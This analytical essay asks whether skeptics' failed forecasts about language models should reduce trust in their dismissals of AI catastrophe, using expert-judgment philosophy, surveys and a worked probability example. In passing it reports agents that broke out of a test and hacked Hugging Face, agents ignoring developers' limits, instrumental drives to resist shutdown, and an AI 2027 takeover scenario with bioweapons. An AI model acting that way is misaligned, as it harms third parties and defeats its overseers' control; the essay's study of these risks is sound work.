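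The objection is stronger against forecasts of dates. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* criticizes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and who thought AI would reach human level by 2027 if straight-line trends simply continued. A straight line is meaningful here only if equal steps along it represent equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that school grades or any other scale work this way. We can rank models by intelligence without knowing how far apart they are, but we need to know the distances to predict when a model will overtake us. Pinker's claim is therefore a fair warning about timetables but a poor reason to think that machines cannot surpass people.

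His remark about observation and experiment has held up even better. The models have had their greatest successes in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. Someone who wants a pathogen to spread undetected through a city has to learn how it behaves in living bodies, and greater intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster. This limit wouldn't necessarily stop an AI, which could read every published experiment and persuade or pay people to run new ones. But it would slow the AI down, which matters a great deal in a scenario that is supposed to end by 2030.

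Pinker and Hanania also discussed whether extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. Their emails began with an article Hanania wrote on the subject, as he explains in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. Noughts and crosses is an extreme example. A competent adult can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better against her than another competent adult could. Persuasion, war and finance are more complicated, and nobody knows how much room for improvement they leave. We can't learn this from better test scores, because they measure how intelligent the models are, not what more intelligence can achieve.

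### The wish to dominate

Pinker's best-known argument is about motives. In 2022 he mocked people for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination." Evolution gave some animals a drive to dominate because it helped them reproduce, but a program doesn't gain such a drive merely by becoming good at solving problems.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI risk for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Whether a machine is trying to cure cancer or make paperclips, it will do better with more money and computing power, and it will fail if someone switches it off. It might therefore seek control without desiring it for its own sake. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly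 Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, also notes that doomers have long held that a machine could kill us without malice.

People who fear catastrophe often appeal to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker also separates intelligence from goals. He infers that a brilliant machine need not want power, while they infer that it need not want anything good for us. Both inferences are correct, but we can't use either to predict what a particular machine will do.

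Some critics deny that machines want anything. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, and treat the answer as a matter of how the reader defines the word. The essay objects that the answer affects what we should predict, and that much of their case makes sense only if machines become conscious.

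The chess program Stockfish defends its queen as persistently as any human player, so a program doesn't have to be conscious to act as if it had a goal. But Stockfish will never stop its owner from turning off the computer during a winning game, because it calculates only what happens on the board. Instrumental convergence applies only to a system whose plans account for the outside world, including the people who can shut it down.

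Pinker is still right that intelligence alone does not produce a drive for power. His argument does not mention capability, but progress in AI has made it less reassuring than it was in 2018. GPT-2 continued a piece of text and then stopped, so the question of what it might do to reach a distant goal hardly arose. Companies now deliberately train agents to pursue goals through long tasks on real computers, with obstacles to get around, because customers will pay for this.

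### Safety by engineering

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker described AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. This is a claim about engineers and the companies that employ them, so a language model's success on exams would not refute it.

Pinker has nevertheless admitted, according to IT之家, that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. Alexander's reply dwells on how Pinker underestimated language models, but this admission does more harm to Pinker's case. A person can underestimate language models and still reasonably trust engineers to make powerful machines safe, but it is much harder to keep trusting them after deciding that their employers are reckless. Singal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not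 notice until Hugging Face told it.

In 2026 Pinker is calling for safety engineering backed by independent oversight, accountability and human control. This is sensible advice, and Alexander might well agree with all of it. But Pinker predicted in 2018 that engineers would make AI safe, and now he is recommending that they do so, which will lower the risk only if people follow his advice.

### From superintelligence to extinction

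Marcus designed his September 2026 argument not to depend on what AI can do. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon, or that they are superintelligent yet. For the sake of argument, he grants both claims and also assumes that nobody manages to unplug the machines. Even then, he says, nobody has properly explained how everyone would die.

He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of how extinction would happen unconvincing. He thinks people who expect doom underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are imagining a war between humans and machines.

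Marcus's mistakes about language models don't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on any of his predictions about them.

He also has some support from people who study weapons. Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments on security, examined three ways AI might help wipe out humanity: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the Los Angeles Times, they concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", but that all three require human action and anyone attempting them would face serious obstacles. Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because they depend on assumptions that nobody can test.

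A detailed scenario is easy to criticize in this way. Pinker opens his November essay with the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed and sets them off with a chemical spray, after which drones hunt down survivors in bunkers and submarines. Any of these steps could go wrong for the AI. But *AI 2027* presents this as one way the world might end, and showing that it is unlikely does not show that the combined probability of all the ways is low.

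People who expect catastrophe usually answer Marcus with a chess analogy. A beginner can be sure that a champion will beat him without knowing which moves the champion will play, and they say we can likewise expect to lose to a superintelligence without knowing how. This is true when both players start with the same pieces, but a champion who has only a king will lose to most beginners who have a full set. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the machine's starting position, meaning how many factories, laboratories, weapons and computer networks people have already let it run. Marcus is right to insist on this kind of detail, though his opponents are right that the position could change quickly if companies and armies keep handing over control.

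His argument also doesn't rule out a catastrophe short of extinction. Killing the last few thousand people in remote places would be far harder than killing a billion in cities, so the obstacles to extinction are not always obstacles to catastrophe. The difficulty of the obstacles that Vermeer's team describes also depends on the attacker. If better models help an attacker overcome them, progress in capability weakens this argument too, though gradually and by an amount that exam scores won't measure.

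Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's more general complaint that believers in the threat build a long chain of reasoning out of one dubious assumption after another. The arithmetic initially supports him. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has an even chance, the probability of all five is about 3 percent. But once two of the steps have happened, the probability rises to 12.5 percent. This kind of objection gets weaker each time a doubtful step comes true, and continued progress in AI was one of those steps. The objection also doesn't account for the possibility that several chains lead to the same disaster.

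Pinker also criticizes the percentages that his opponents attach to their fears. Robbins quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". He has a point, since there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate the odds. But someone who calls the risk negligible is also giving an estimate, and has no past cases to base it on either.

The models' progress has strengthened one argument on Pinker's side. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the story becomes. An AI that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against it, and might help us deal with asteroids or climate change. The more capable AI is, the more it can help. But the comparison is not quite even, because people have to manufacture a vaccine and persuade others to take it, while an attacker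 needs only one release to succeed. Help with asteroids also doesn't reduce the danger of losing control of the AI itself.

### Mitchell's case in the Munk Debate

Mitchell's partner in the 2023 debate was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and their opponents were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. She argued that the existential threat was speculative, with little evidence behind it, and that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. At the start, about two-thirds of the audience agreed that AI was an existential threat. Her side won by changing the minds of a few percent of the audience.

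Progress has affected the two objections in Mitchell's wider work differently. In a 2021 paper she listed common fallacies about AI, including the belief that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. Chess programs, for example, had led only to better chess. Language models have weakened this claim about capability, because training a model to predict words has produced a single system that translates, programs and proves theorems. Mitchell can still argue that such a system lacks human understanding, but even if she is right, a danger that comes from what the system does would remain.

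Her other objection, which she made in *The New York Times* in 2019, is that a machine intelligent enough to outwit humanity would not misread what people wanted from it. Pinker has said much the same about the paperclip maximiser. Progress in language models has helped the skeptics on this point, since current models correctly interpret a request for as many paperclips as possible as not including killing people for raw material. A machine that takes every request literally, like the genie in the story, is harder to believe in now that machines can follow ordinary conversation.

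Mitchell's objection rules out only one route to disaster, because a machine can understand what people want and still not do it. An embezzler, for example, understands exactly what his employer expects of him. Anyone who argued that AI would cause disaster by taking instructions too literally now has to explain why a system that understands our wishes would act against them. That explanation will concern how developers train the system and what the training rewards.

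Her complaint about speculation also applies only to the evidence available in 2023. In 2026, agents ignored their developers' limits, which is a kind of evidence that Bengio and Tegmark did not have. It bears on whether companies can control their systems, but much less on whether losing control would kill everyone.

### Arguments about the effects of alarm

Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, discusses three objections to talk of doom that Pinker was already using, none of which concerns capability or the risk itself: many past predictions of disaster were wrong, worrying about AI uses up resources, and constant warnings have a cumulative psychological effect. Freitas-Groff replies that past false alarms cannot justify ignoring every new one, and that the complaint about resources is circular, since we should spend money on the problem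 if the risk is serious.

Marcus has a newer complaint of the same type. He argues that ten years of doomer talk have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more whenever someone says that AI will kill us all. He may well be right. If so, people who fear AI should think harder about how they talk about it, but the danger they describe is no less likely.

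### Hofstadter and others

Zvi claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do. If he is right, most dismissals of AI risk depend on a capability premise, as Anna's does, and the failure of that premise ought to change many minds.

Hofstadter is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind. He had thought that machines with anything like human intelligence were probably centuries away. In the 2023 interview, he described how machines had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, including chess, Go and translation. Language models troubled him more personally. He had spent his career arguing that a mind depends on loops, in which a system turns back on itself, but these programs wrote remarkably well while passing information in only one direction to produce each word. He now expected AI to become as incomprehensible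 to us as we are to cockroaches.

Hofstadter was already afraid of AI before his reversal. Mitchell, his former student, describes in a 2019 book how he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he was terrified of it. He feared then that a few simple tricks might be enough to produce music as moving as Chopin's, which would show that the human spirit was shallower than he had believed. In 2023 he was also worried about what the machines might soon do to us.

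Hofstadter's new premise supported only the claim he made, that AI could conceivably destroy humanity. He did not say that this was likely or describe how it would happen. Someone who gives up the belief that machines will remain weak has good reason to stop ruling out a catastrophe. To put the chance at one in five, that person would also need views about motives, engineering and war, and GPT-4's skill with words gave no basis for those views.

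Other people expect a great deal of AI and still doubt that it will kill us. The philosopher Dan Williams told Mounk, in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time, though he stresses how uncertain almost everything about it is. Williams and Kaplan seem to count against Zvi's claim, but they don't refute it. Zvi distinguishes between expecting AI to do many more things and expecting it to do nearly everything better than people within our lifetimes. A person can believe that machines already have roughly human range and still doubt that they will go far beyond it, in which case their view of the risk still depends on a premise about AI's capabilities.

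Kaplan's own reasons are different. He told Mounk that extinction by AI is "a made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films and other science fiction. That may explain why the idea is popular, but many things, such as submarines and Moon landings, appeared in science fiction before they became real. Kaplan contrasts AI with existential risks that he does take seriously, naming biological warfare first. If AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, better models will increase that risk.

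## When a failed prediction lowers trust in the person who made it

Marcus's failed forecasts about language models don't refute his case against extinction. But part of that case is his judgment that people who expect doom know nothing about how war works. Most readers don't know enough about war to check that judgment, so they have to decide how far to trust him, and his failed forecasts may be a reason to trust him less.

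A loss of credibility also affects claims that nobody has checked. If a patient learns that her doctor misread two X-rays last year, she would be sensible to want a second opinion on the X-ray he read this morning, even though she has learned nothing new about that X-ray itself.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when this kind of reasoning is justified. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how someone with no training in a subject, whom he called a novice, can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

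1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. the number of other experts who agree with each of them
3. the opinion of people qualified to judge experts, including the degrees and other credentials they award
4. signs that an expert has an interest in the answer, or a bias
5. the experts' track records

Arguments are hard for a novice to use because they rest on claims that only a specialist can check. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, but a well-prepared debater can answer every objection without being right. Pinker gave a similar reason for refusing to debate Alexander. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently, and credentials mostly show that other experts agree with the holder. Experts' interests matter too, and are easier to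 discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. But often both experts have something to gain.

Goldman wrote that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence", because a novice can check predictions against what happened. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether there is one. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must know something that other people don't. Luck is an unlikely explanation when a question has thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works.

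Claims about language models have become checkable in this way. In early 2020 it took some expertise to form a good opinion on whether a larger model could count trophies, but now anyone can find out by asking one.

However, Goldman's account supports the case against the skeptics less than it first seems to. His examples are successes on hard questions, and a novice learns much less from a failure on a question that is easy to guess. Someone who tossed a coin to predict whether progress would soon stall would be wrong half the time. Goldman also means success on earlier questions in the same domain. An astronomer's record of predicting eclipses is a reason to trust her about the next eclipse, but hardly about earthquakes. The two sides dispute whether AI capability and AI catastrophe belong to one domain.

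Levy, another philosopher, doubts that novices can use track records at all in the disputes where they most need them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) gives the example of a mechanic who replaces a driver's brake pads. The driver can tell that the new pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In long-running disputes, the experts disagree even about what counts as a success or whether an earlier success is relevant to the present question. Levy argues that if the record were easy to read, the dispute would already be over. He thinks novices mostly use Goldman's criteria to extend trust from people they already believe to new people.

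Marcus and Habryka reached very different totals when they scored Marcus's predictions for 2024, which supports Levy's objection. The objection is weaker when the person who made the mistake admits it, as Pinker reportedly has, because a novice needs no expertise to accept the admission. It is still difficult to decide whether a mistake about language programs is relevant to a judgment about humanity's survival.

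### The argument and its missing step

People who hold failed predictions against the skeptics rarely spell out their reasoning, but it needs something like the following premises:

1. The person made a mistake about what AI could do.
2. The mistake came from the way the person judges AI, and was not just bad luck.
3. The person judged AI in the same way when dismissing catastrophic risk.

If all three are true, the dismissal deserves less trust than it would have without the mistake. In his letter to Pinker, Alexander gives considerable evidence that Pinker made mistakes. He stresses that Pinker made them at every generation of models, which suggests that they were not bad luck. He gives much less evidence connecting them with Pinker's opinion about catastrophe, except where the mistakes and the opinion share a premise.

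A failed prediction should lower trust in a person's other predictions only if whatever caused the error could affect those too. Suppose a weather forecaster's thermometer reads five degrees too low, and she wrongly predicts frost for Monday as a result. Anyone who knows this should also doubt her prediction of snow for Tuesday. The error gives them no reason to doubt her prediction of strong winds for Wednesday, because she didn't use the thermometer for it. So before discounting a skeptic's view of catastrophe because of a failed prediction about language models, a listener should ask what might have caused the failure and whether it also affects that view.

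### A theory of intelligence

A failed prediction about language models may lower trust in a person's dismissal of AI risk if the same theory of intelligence led to both. Pinker is the most plausible example. He thinks intelligence is not a single quantity, which makes it natural to doubt that a larger model will be better at everything and that a machine could become superintelligent. Marcus is a poor example because his belief that minds need built-in structure shaped his forecasts about language models but isn't part of his argument about extinction.

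Surveys of people who work on AI give some idea of how often the two kinds of opinion go together. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced language models, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Respondents who thought a model trained only on text could understand language in some sense were more likely to think recent work had brought artificial general intelligence closer (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who saw such progress were also more likely to think decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

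That is what we would expect if a single outlook lay behind both opinions. But the organisers stressed that none of their correlations was extremely strong, and that individuals didn't divide cleanly into camps. The women in the survey were an exception to the pattern. Only 37 percent of them thought that text-only models could understand language, compared with 58 percent of the men, yet 46 percent of the women found a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

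A smaller, more recent survey points to a different outlook. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Those who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. This view is mainly about motives and control, so a person could hold it and still expect machines to be highly intelligent, as Kaplan seems to.

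Field also asked whether existing methods of machine learning can produce artificial general intelligence. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. The groups that doubted this more also agreed more that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57 in the same order. But there were only about ten safety researchers, and Field found most of them through a fellowship in AI safety, which people presumably apply for because they are already worried.

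### Slowness to change one's mind

People who respond slowly to new evidence will do badly in any field that changes quickly. If Pinker's doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023 came from this habit, his view of AI risk is probably out of date too.

By the autumn of 2026, Pinker had reportedly admitted that he underestimated both the models and the recklessness of the companies, and he was calling for independent oversight. These are changes of mind about the danger as well as the technology. They came late, but a listener who lost trust in Pinker because he seemed stubborn should regain some of it.

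Field ran a small experiment on persuasion as part of his survey. He asked participants for their opinions before and after they read a short text, which was either a warning about advanced technology or, for comparison, a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. Their worry increased slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that people have settled worldviews that are hard to revise. But the experiment can't show that people who dismiss the risk are especially stubborn, because many participants were already worried. And an expert who has thought about a subject for years probably shouldn't change her mind much after five minutes of reading.

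### Distrust of the industry

AI companies say that their products are extremely capable and that they may be dangerous. Someone who discounts everything the companies say will tend to underestimate both the capabilities and the danger. Distrust of the companies is therefore a plausible common cause of both errors. It is also reasonable, since Goldman's drug studies show how much a sponsor's interest can affect what researchers report.

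In the 2022 survey, specialists who thought private firms had too much influence on their field also tended to think the field was too focused on making models larger. This correlation (0.43) was the strongest between different parts of the survey. Bender has similarly objected that the press treats people from the industry as the experts.

But distrust can also make people more worried. Marcus thinks AI companies exaggerate what their models can do, and he calls their work incredibly dangerous partly because he doesn't trust the people doing it. The effect of distrust depends on whether someone mainly doubts the companies' claims or their intentions.

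Distrust of AI companies was also a better excuse for underrating the models in 2020 than it is now. Independent mathematicians have certified the Riemann proof, and anyone can test a model at home. Some evidence of danger comes from outside the companies, as when Hugging Face discovered that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. Someone who still dismisses such evidence because the companies profit from it is making a mistake that would affect their judgment of both how capable and how dangerous the models are.

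### Unfamiliarity

The simplest explanation of a bad forecast is that the forecaster hadn't used the latest models. Someone whose picture of AI comes from GPT-3's mistakes will underestimate what an agent can do in 2026, including the harm it could cause. This would explain both the failed prediction and the underestimate of risk, but an afternoon with a current model would do more to correct them than any change in how the person reasons. The explanation also doesn't fit every skeptic, since Marcus became known for testing models and publishing the results.

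Unfamiliarity with the arguments about risk is a separate issue from failed predictions. Of Field's participants, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is one of the main reasons to expect a machine to resist being switched off. Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew a fair amount about it, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

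Field suggests that much skepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing this literature. His figures are consistent with this but don't strongly support it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowledge of the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation may exist because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could likewise attribute their worry to a lack of knowledge.

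A skeptic who doesn't know the arguments about AI risk deserves less trust on risk for that reason alone. A reader can check whether the skeptic knows those arguments by looking at what the skeptic has written about them, without considering any forecasts about language models.

### How large the discount might be

This example uses invented numbers to show how a common cause affects a listener's trust. A person is "sound" on a subject if their way of judging it is reliable. Of 1,000 public commentators on AI, 400 are sound on both capability and risk, 100 on capability only, 100 on risk only, and 400 on neither. Those sound on capability have a 20 percent chance of making an error like the trophy forecast, and the others have a 60 percent chance.

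| Commentators | Number | Number who make the error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound on both | 400 | 80 |
| Sound on capability only | 100 | 20 |
| Sound on risk only | 100 | 60 |
| Sound on neither | 400 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 |

Of the 1,000 commentators, 500 are sound on risk, so before hearing about the error, a listener should give a commentator a 50 percent chance of being sound. Hearing about it should lower her trust to 35 percent, because 140 (80 plus 60) of the 400 commentators who make the error are sound on risk.

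The error lowers trust only because the two kinds of soundness are correlated. If they were independent, each of the four groups would have 250 people, and the numbers of people making the error would be 50, 50, 150 and 150. Half of those 400 people would be sound on risk, so the listener's trust would stay at 0.5 however embarrassing the error was.

Now suppose the listener starts by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is serious, and a commentator dismisses it. If the commentator is sound on risk, the chance of a dismissal is 90 percent when the risk is not serious and 30 percent when it is. If the commentator is unsound, the chance is 60 percent either way, so the opinion gives no information about whether the risk is serious.

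If the listener's trust is 0.5, she should put the probability of a dismissal at 0.75 if the risk is not serious (halfway between 0.9 and 0.6) and 0.45 if it is (halfway between 0.3 and 0.6). Her new estimate of the chance that the risk is serious is 0.45 divided by the sum of the two, or 37.5 percent. If she knows about the error and her trust is only 0.35, the two probabilities become 0.705 and 0.495, and her estimate is about 41 percent.

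The commentator's opinion therefore moves her estimate by 12.5 percentage points without the error and by 8.75 with it, which is 30 percent less. With these numbers, the shift is always 25 points multiplied by her trust. If her trust fell to zero, she would ignore the commentator and go back to 50 percent, but not above it.

Repeated errors of this kind can lower a listener's trust in a commentator on risk only so far. After three separate errors, she can be almost certain that he is unsound on capability, but her trust in him on risk falls only to about 0.22. It can never fall below 0.2, because 100 of the 500 people who are unsound on capability are still sound on risk. Even after a hundred errors, his dismissal would still take five points off her estimate, leaving it no higher than 45 percent. To discount him further, she would need evidence about how he judges risk, which more failed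 predictions about GPT-3 would not provide.

The size of the discount also depends on how many good judges made the same mistake. Suppose the speed of progress surprised nearly everyone, so that even commentators who are sound on capability had a 50 percent chance of making this mistake. The listener's trust would then fall only from 0.5 to about 0.47, and her estimate would be about 38 percent, close to the 37.5 percent she would have reached without knowing about the error.

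The mistake seems to have been common among well-informed people. In the 2022 survey, half of the specialists thought that solving some important practical problems with language would require explicit structures drawn from linguistic theory, such as diagrams of how a sentence fits together. This view hasn't strictly been refuted, since the question was only about some problems, but developers have made enormous progress without such structures. A psychologist who shared the specialists' expectations was no worse a judge than many people who worked on language programs for a living.

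### Counting one mistake twice

A failed forecast can weaken an argument by removing a premise, and it can damage the forecaster's reputation. Both can happen at once, but it is easy to count the same failure against a skeptic twice.

Anna, the imaginary skeptic from the earlier calculation, put the risk at 0.3 percent because she thought highly capable AI was unlikely. Correcting that one probability raised her estimate to 5.4 percent. Her mistake alone is no reason to distrust the new estimate, which no longer includes the wrong number. The estimate still depends on her other two numbers, the chance that a capable AI would act against us and the chance that it would then kill on a vast scale. A listener should doubt those only if whatever misled Anna about capability probably misled her about them too.

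Suppose a dismissal has 12.5 points of weight, and half of this depends on the premise that models will stall. When the premise fails, 6.25 points remain. If the listener also trusts the speaker 30 percent less, she should take 30 percent off those 6.25 points, which leaves about 4.4. If she instead subtracts 30 percent of the original 12.5, she is left with 2.5, because she has also discounted the part of the argument she had already discarded. If the whole dismissal depended on the failed premise, no weight remains for a loss of trust to reduce.

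In his letter, Alexander uses Pinker's three doubts about progress both as evidence about the models and as a reason to trust Pinker less, so readers may make this mistake and think they have been given two separate objections. If Pinker held one opinion from 2019 to 2023 and expressed it three times, the doubts are also closer to one error than to three independent ones.

Readers should also limit any loss of trust to claims they accept on the person's word. Anyone can judge Pinker's point that jet planes don't crave cattle, so his record hardly matters there. It matters more when he calls most doom scenarios preposterous and readers can't judge the biology or computer security involved.

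### From a few critics to a whole discipline

Failed predictions by a few prominent people are not enough to show that linguists and cognitive scientists in general are poor judges of AI. Levy accepts that outsiders may have reason to distrust a whole field if it has a bad record, but he specifies that this means the record of the field, not of individuals who may be unrepresentative. Pinker, Marcus, Chomsky and Bender are well known, and journalists call them, because they write for the public and hold strong opinions. The many psycholinguists who had no opinion about GPT-2, or had a correct one, left no quotations to collect.

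Even specialists can badly misjudge what their colleagues think. In the 2022 survey, they guessed how many of their colleagues agreed with each statement. On average, they guessed that 47 percent believed larger versions of existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. The organisers suggest that public discussion of ever-larger models had given a false impression of what most researchers believed. Someone who judges cognitive science by a few famous skeptics could similarly overestimate how many cognitive scientists share their skepticism.

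The history of the field also makes it hard to judge cognitive scientists as a group. If Pinker's errors count against cognitive science, the success of the neural networks that the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland championed should count in its favour. A fair judgement would also take into account that Gopnik was careful to say "yet" and that Hofstadter changed his mind.

Several skeptics who agree are not always stronger evidence than one. Goldman used probability theory to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have followed the first whether or not the first was right. In the example above, one dismissal from a commentator with no known errors lowered the listener's estimate from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. A second such commentator who had reached the same view independently would lower it to about 26 percent, while one who simply repeated the first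 commentator's view would leave it at 37.5 percent.

Real colleagues' views are usually only partly independent. Marcus, for instance, was Pinker's student. If the two had made the same forecast for the same reason, a listener who gave their agreement less than twice the weight of one opinion should also count their shared failure as less than two failures.

A survey of cognitive scientists' views on AI catastrophe would help, but none appears to exist. The closest surveys asked people in other fields, and their questions differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers the team analysed, about 3 percent named a threat to human existence. We can infer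 little from this about how many researchers would dismiss the threat, because a person can put the chance of extinction at one in ten and still worry more about misinformation, which has already begun.

Older figures suggest that theorists may be more worried about AI than engineers are. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, conducted between 2012 and 2014. People in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent. Philosophers of AI are closer to cognitive science than engineers are, but many of them may have chosen their field because they were already afraid of AI.

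Surveys may also miss some skeptics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to fill in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions took the existential danger for granted. If psychologists who dismiss the danger refuse for the same reason, even a survey sent to every cognitive scientist would make the field look more worried than it is.

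## Whether judging capability and judging risk are separate skills

In the invented example of 1,000 commentators, a failed prediction about language models reduced trust in a commentator's dismissal of AI risk only because people who judged capability well also tended to judge risk well. If the two skills are unrelated in real life, a failed prediction should not reduce that trust at all.

There is a good argument that judging capability and judging risk are at least partly separate skills, because judging the risk of catastrophe also requires knowledge of diseases, armies, companies and governments. Pinker's mistakes about GPT-3 don't suggest that he misunderstands viruses, and a programmer who accurately predicted GPT-4's abilities might know nothing about them.

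### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) calls experts "epistemic trespassers" when they pass judgment on a question in someone else's field without the competence it requires. ("Epistemic" means to do with knowledge.) One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work, he accused them of fraud.

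The philosopher Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions. Experts in a field have enough of the evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. They can still be wrong, and Ballantyne counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day although many of Newton's views were mistaken. By this standard, failed forecasts about language models don't show that Pinker or Marcus lacks expertise on language and the mind, since the evidence available in 2020 may have misled competent people.

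Trespassing is harder to notice when a question belongs to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls such questions "hybridized". His example is what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A good answer needs evidence from palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, so a geologist who answers alone lacks some of the evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Ballantyne argues that an expert who realises this has reason to be less confident, unless she can defend her judgment in some other way.

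Ballantyne considers three defences and thinks each rarely works. A trespasser might say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, as Ballantyne says of astrology. A skeptic could take this view of AI safety research, but would need to know the field well enough to show that it is worthless, and could hardly say the same of virology or computer security.

Another defence, that evidence from the expert's own field settles the matter, fails because some risks don't depend on that evidence. Even if psychologists proved that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, terrorists might still use AI to make a weapon.

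Experiments discussed by Ballantyne give only limited support to the defence that a clever person's skills carry over to other tasks. In one, boys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target, which was not where it appeared to be because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about this effect adjusted faster than the others, but the new task was almost the same as the old one. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure. Skills can also carry over when they shouldn't. About three-quarters of a group of schoolchildren gave a number when asked how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats.

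Ballantyne adds that trespassers usually have no track record in the field they enter. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz brilliantly without having studied it, we should hear her play before we believe her. By the same reasoning, a ruined Mozart concerto wouldn't show that she plays jazz badly. A psychologist's distinguished career and her bad forecasts about language models are therefore both weak evidence of how well she judges catastrophic AI risk.

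Experts who want to stay within their competence can make conditional claims. A linguist might say that if a particular disaster requires a machine to understand what people mean, language models will not cause it, and leave others to decide whether it does require that. Gopnik's argument about cultural technology is similarly limited in scope.

### Which fields catastrophic risk draws on

Catastrophic AI risk is a hybrid question, so it helps to divide it into smaller ones, just as Anna's estimate was made up of three numbers.

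| Smaller question | Fields with relevant evidence | What cognitive scientists can add |
|---|---|---|
| How capable will AI become? | Machine learning, economics, chip manufacturing | Comparisons with how people think and learn |
| Will AI act against its makers' wishes? | Machine learning, computer security | Ways to tell whether behaviour shows a goal |
| Could AI, or people using it, kill on a vast scale? | Microbiology, public health, military strategy | Little, except on how people can be manipulated |
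| Would anyone stop it in time? | Politics, law, the study of accidents | Some knowledge of how people respond to danger |

Nobody is an expert in all of these fields, and even a specialist can misjudge a question that involves two of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* mentions a study in which biology experts and skilled forecasters drastically underestimated how much language models would help people do biological work. The biologists presumably knew enough biology but didn't know what the models could do.

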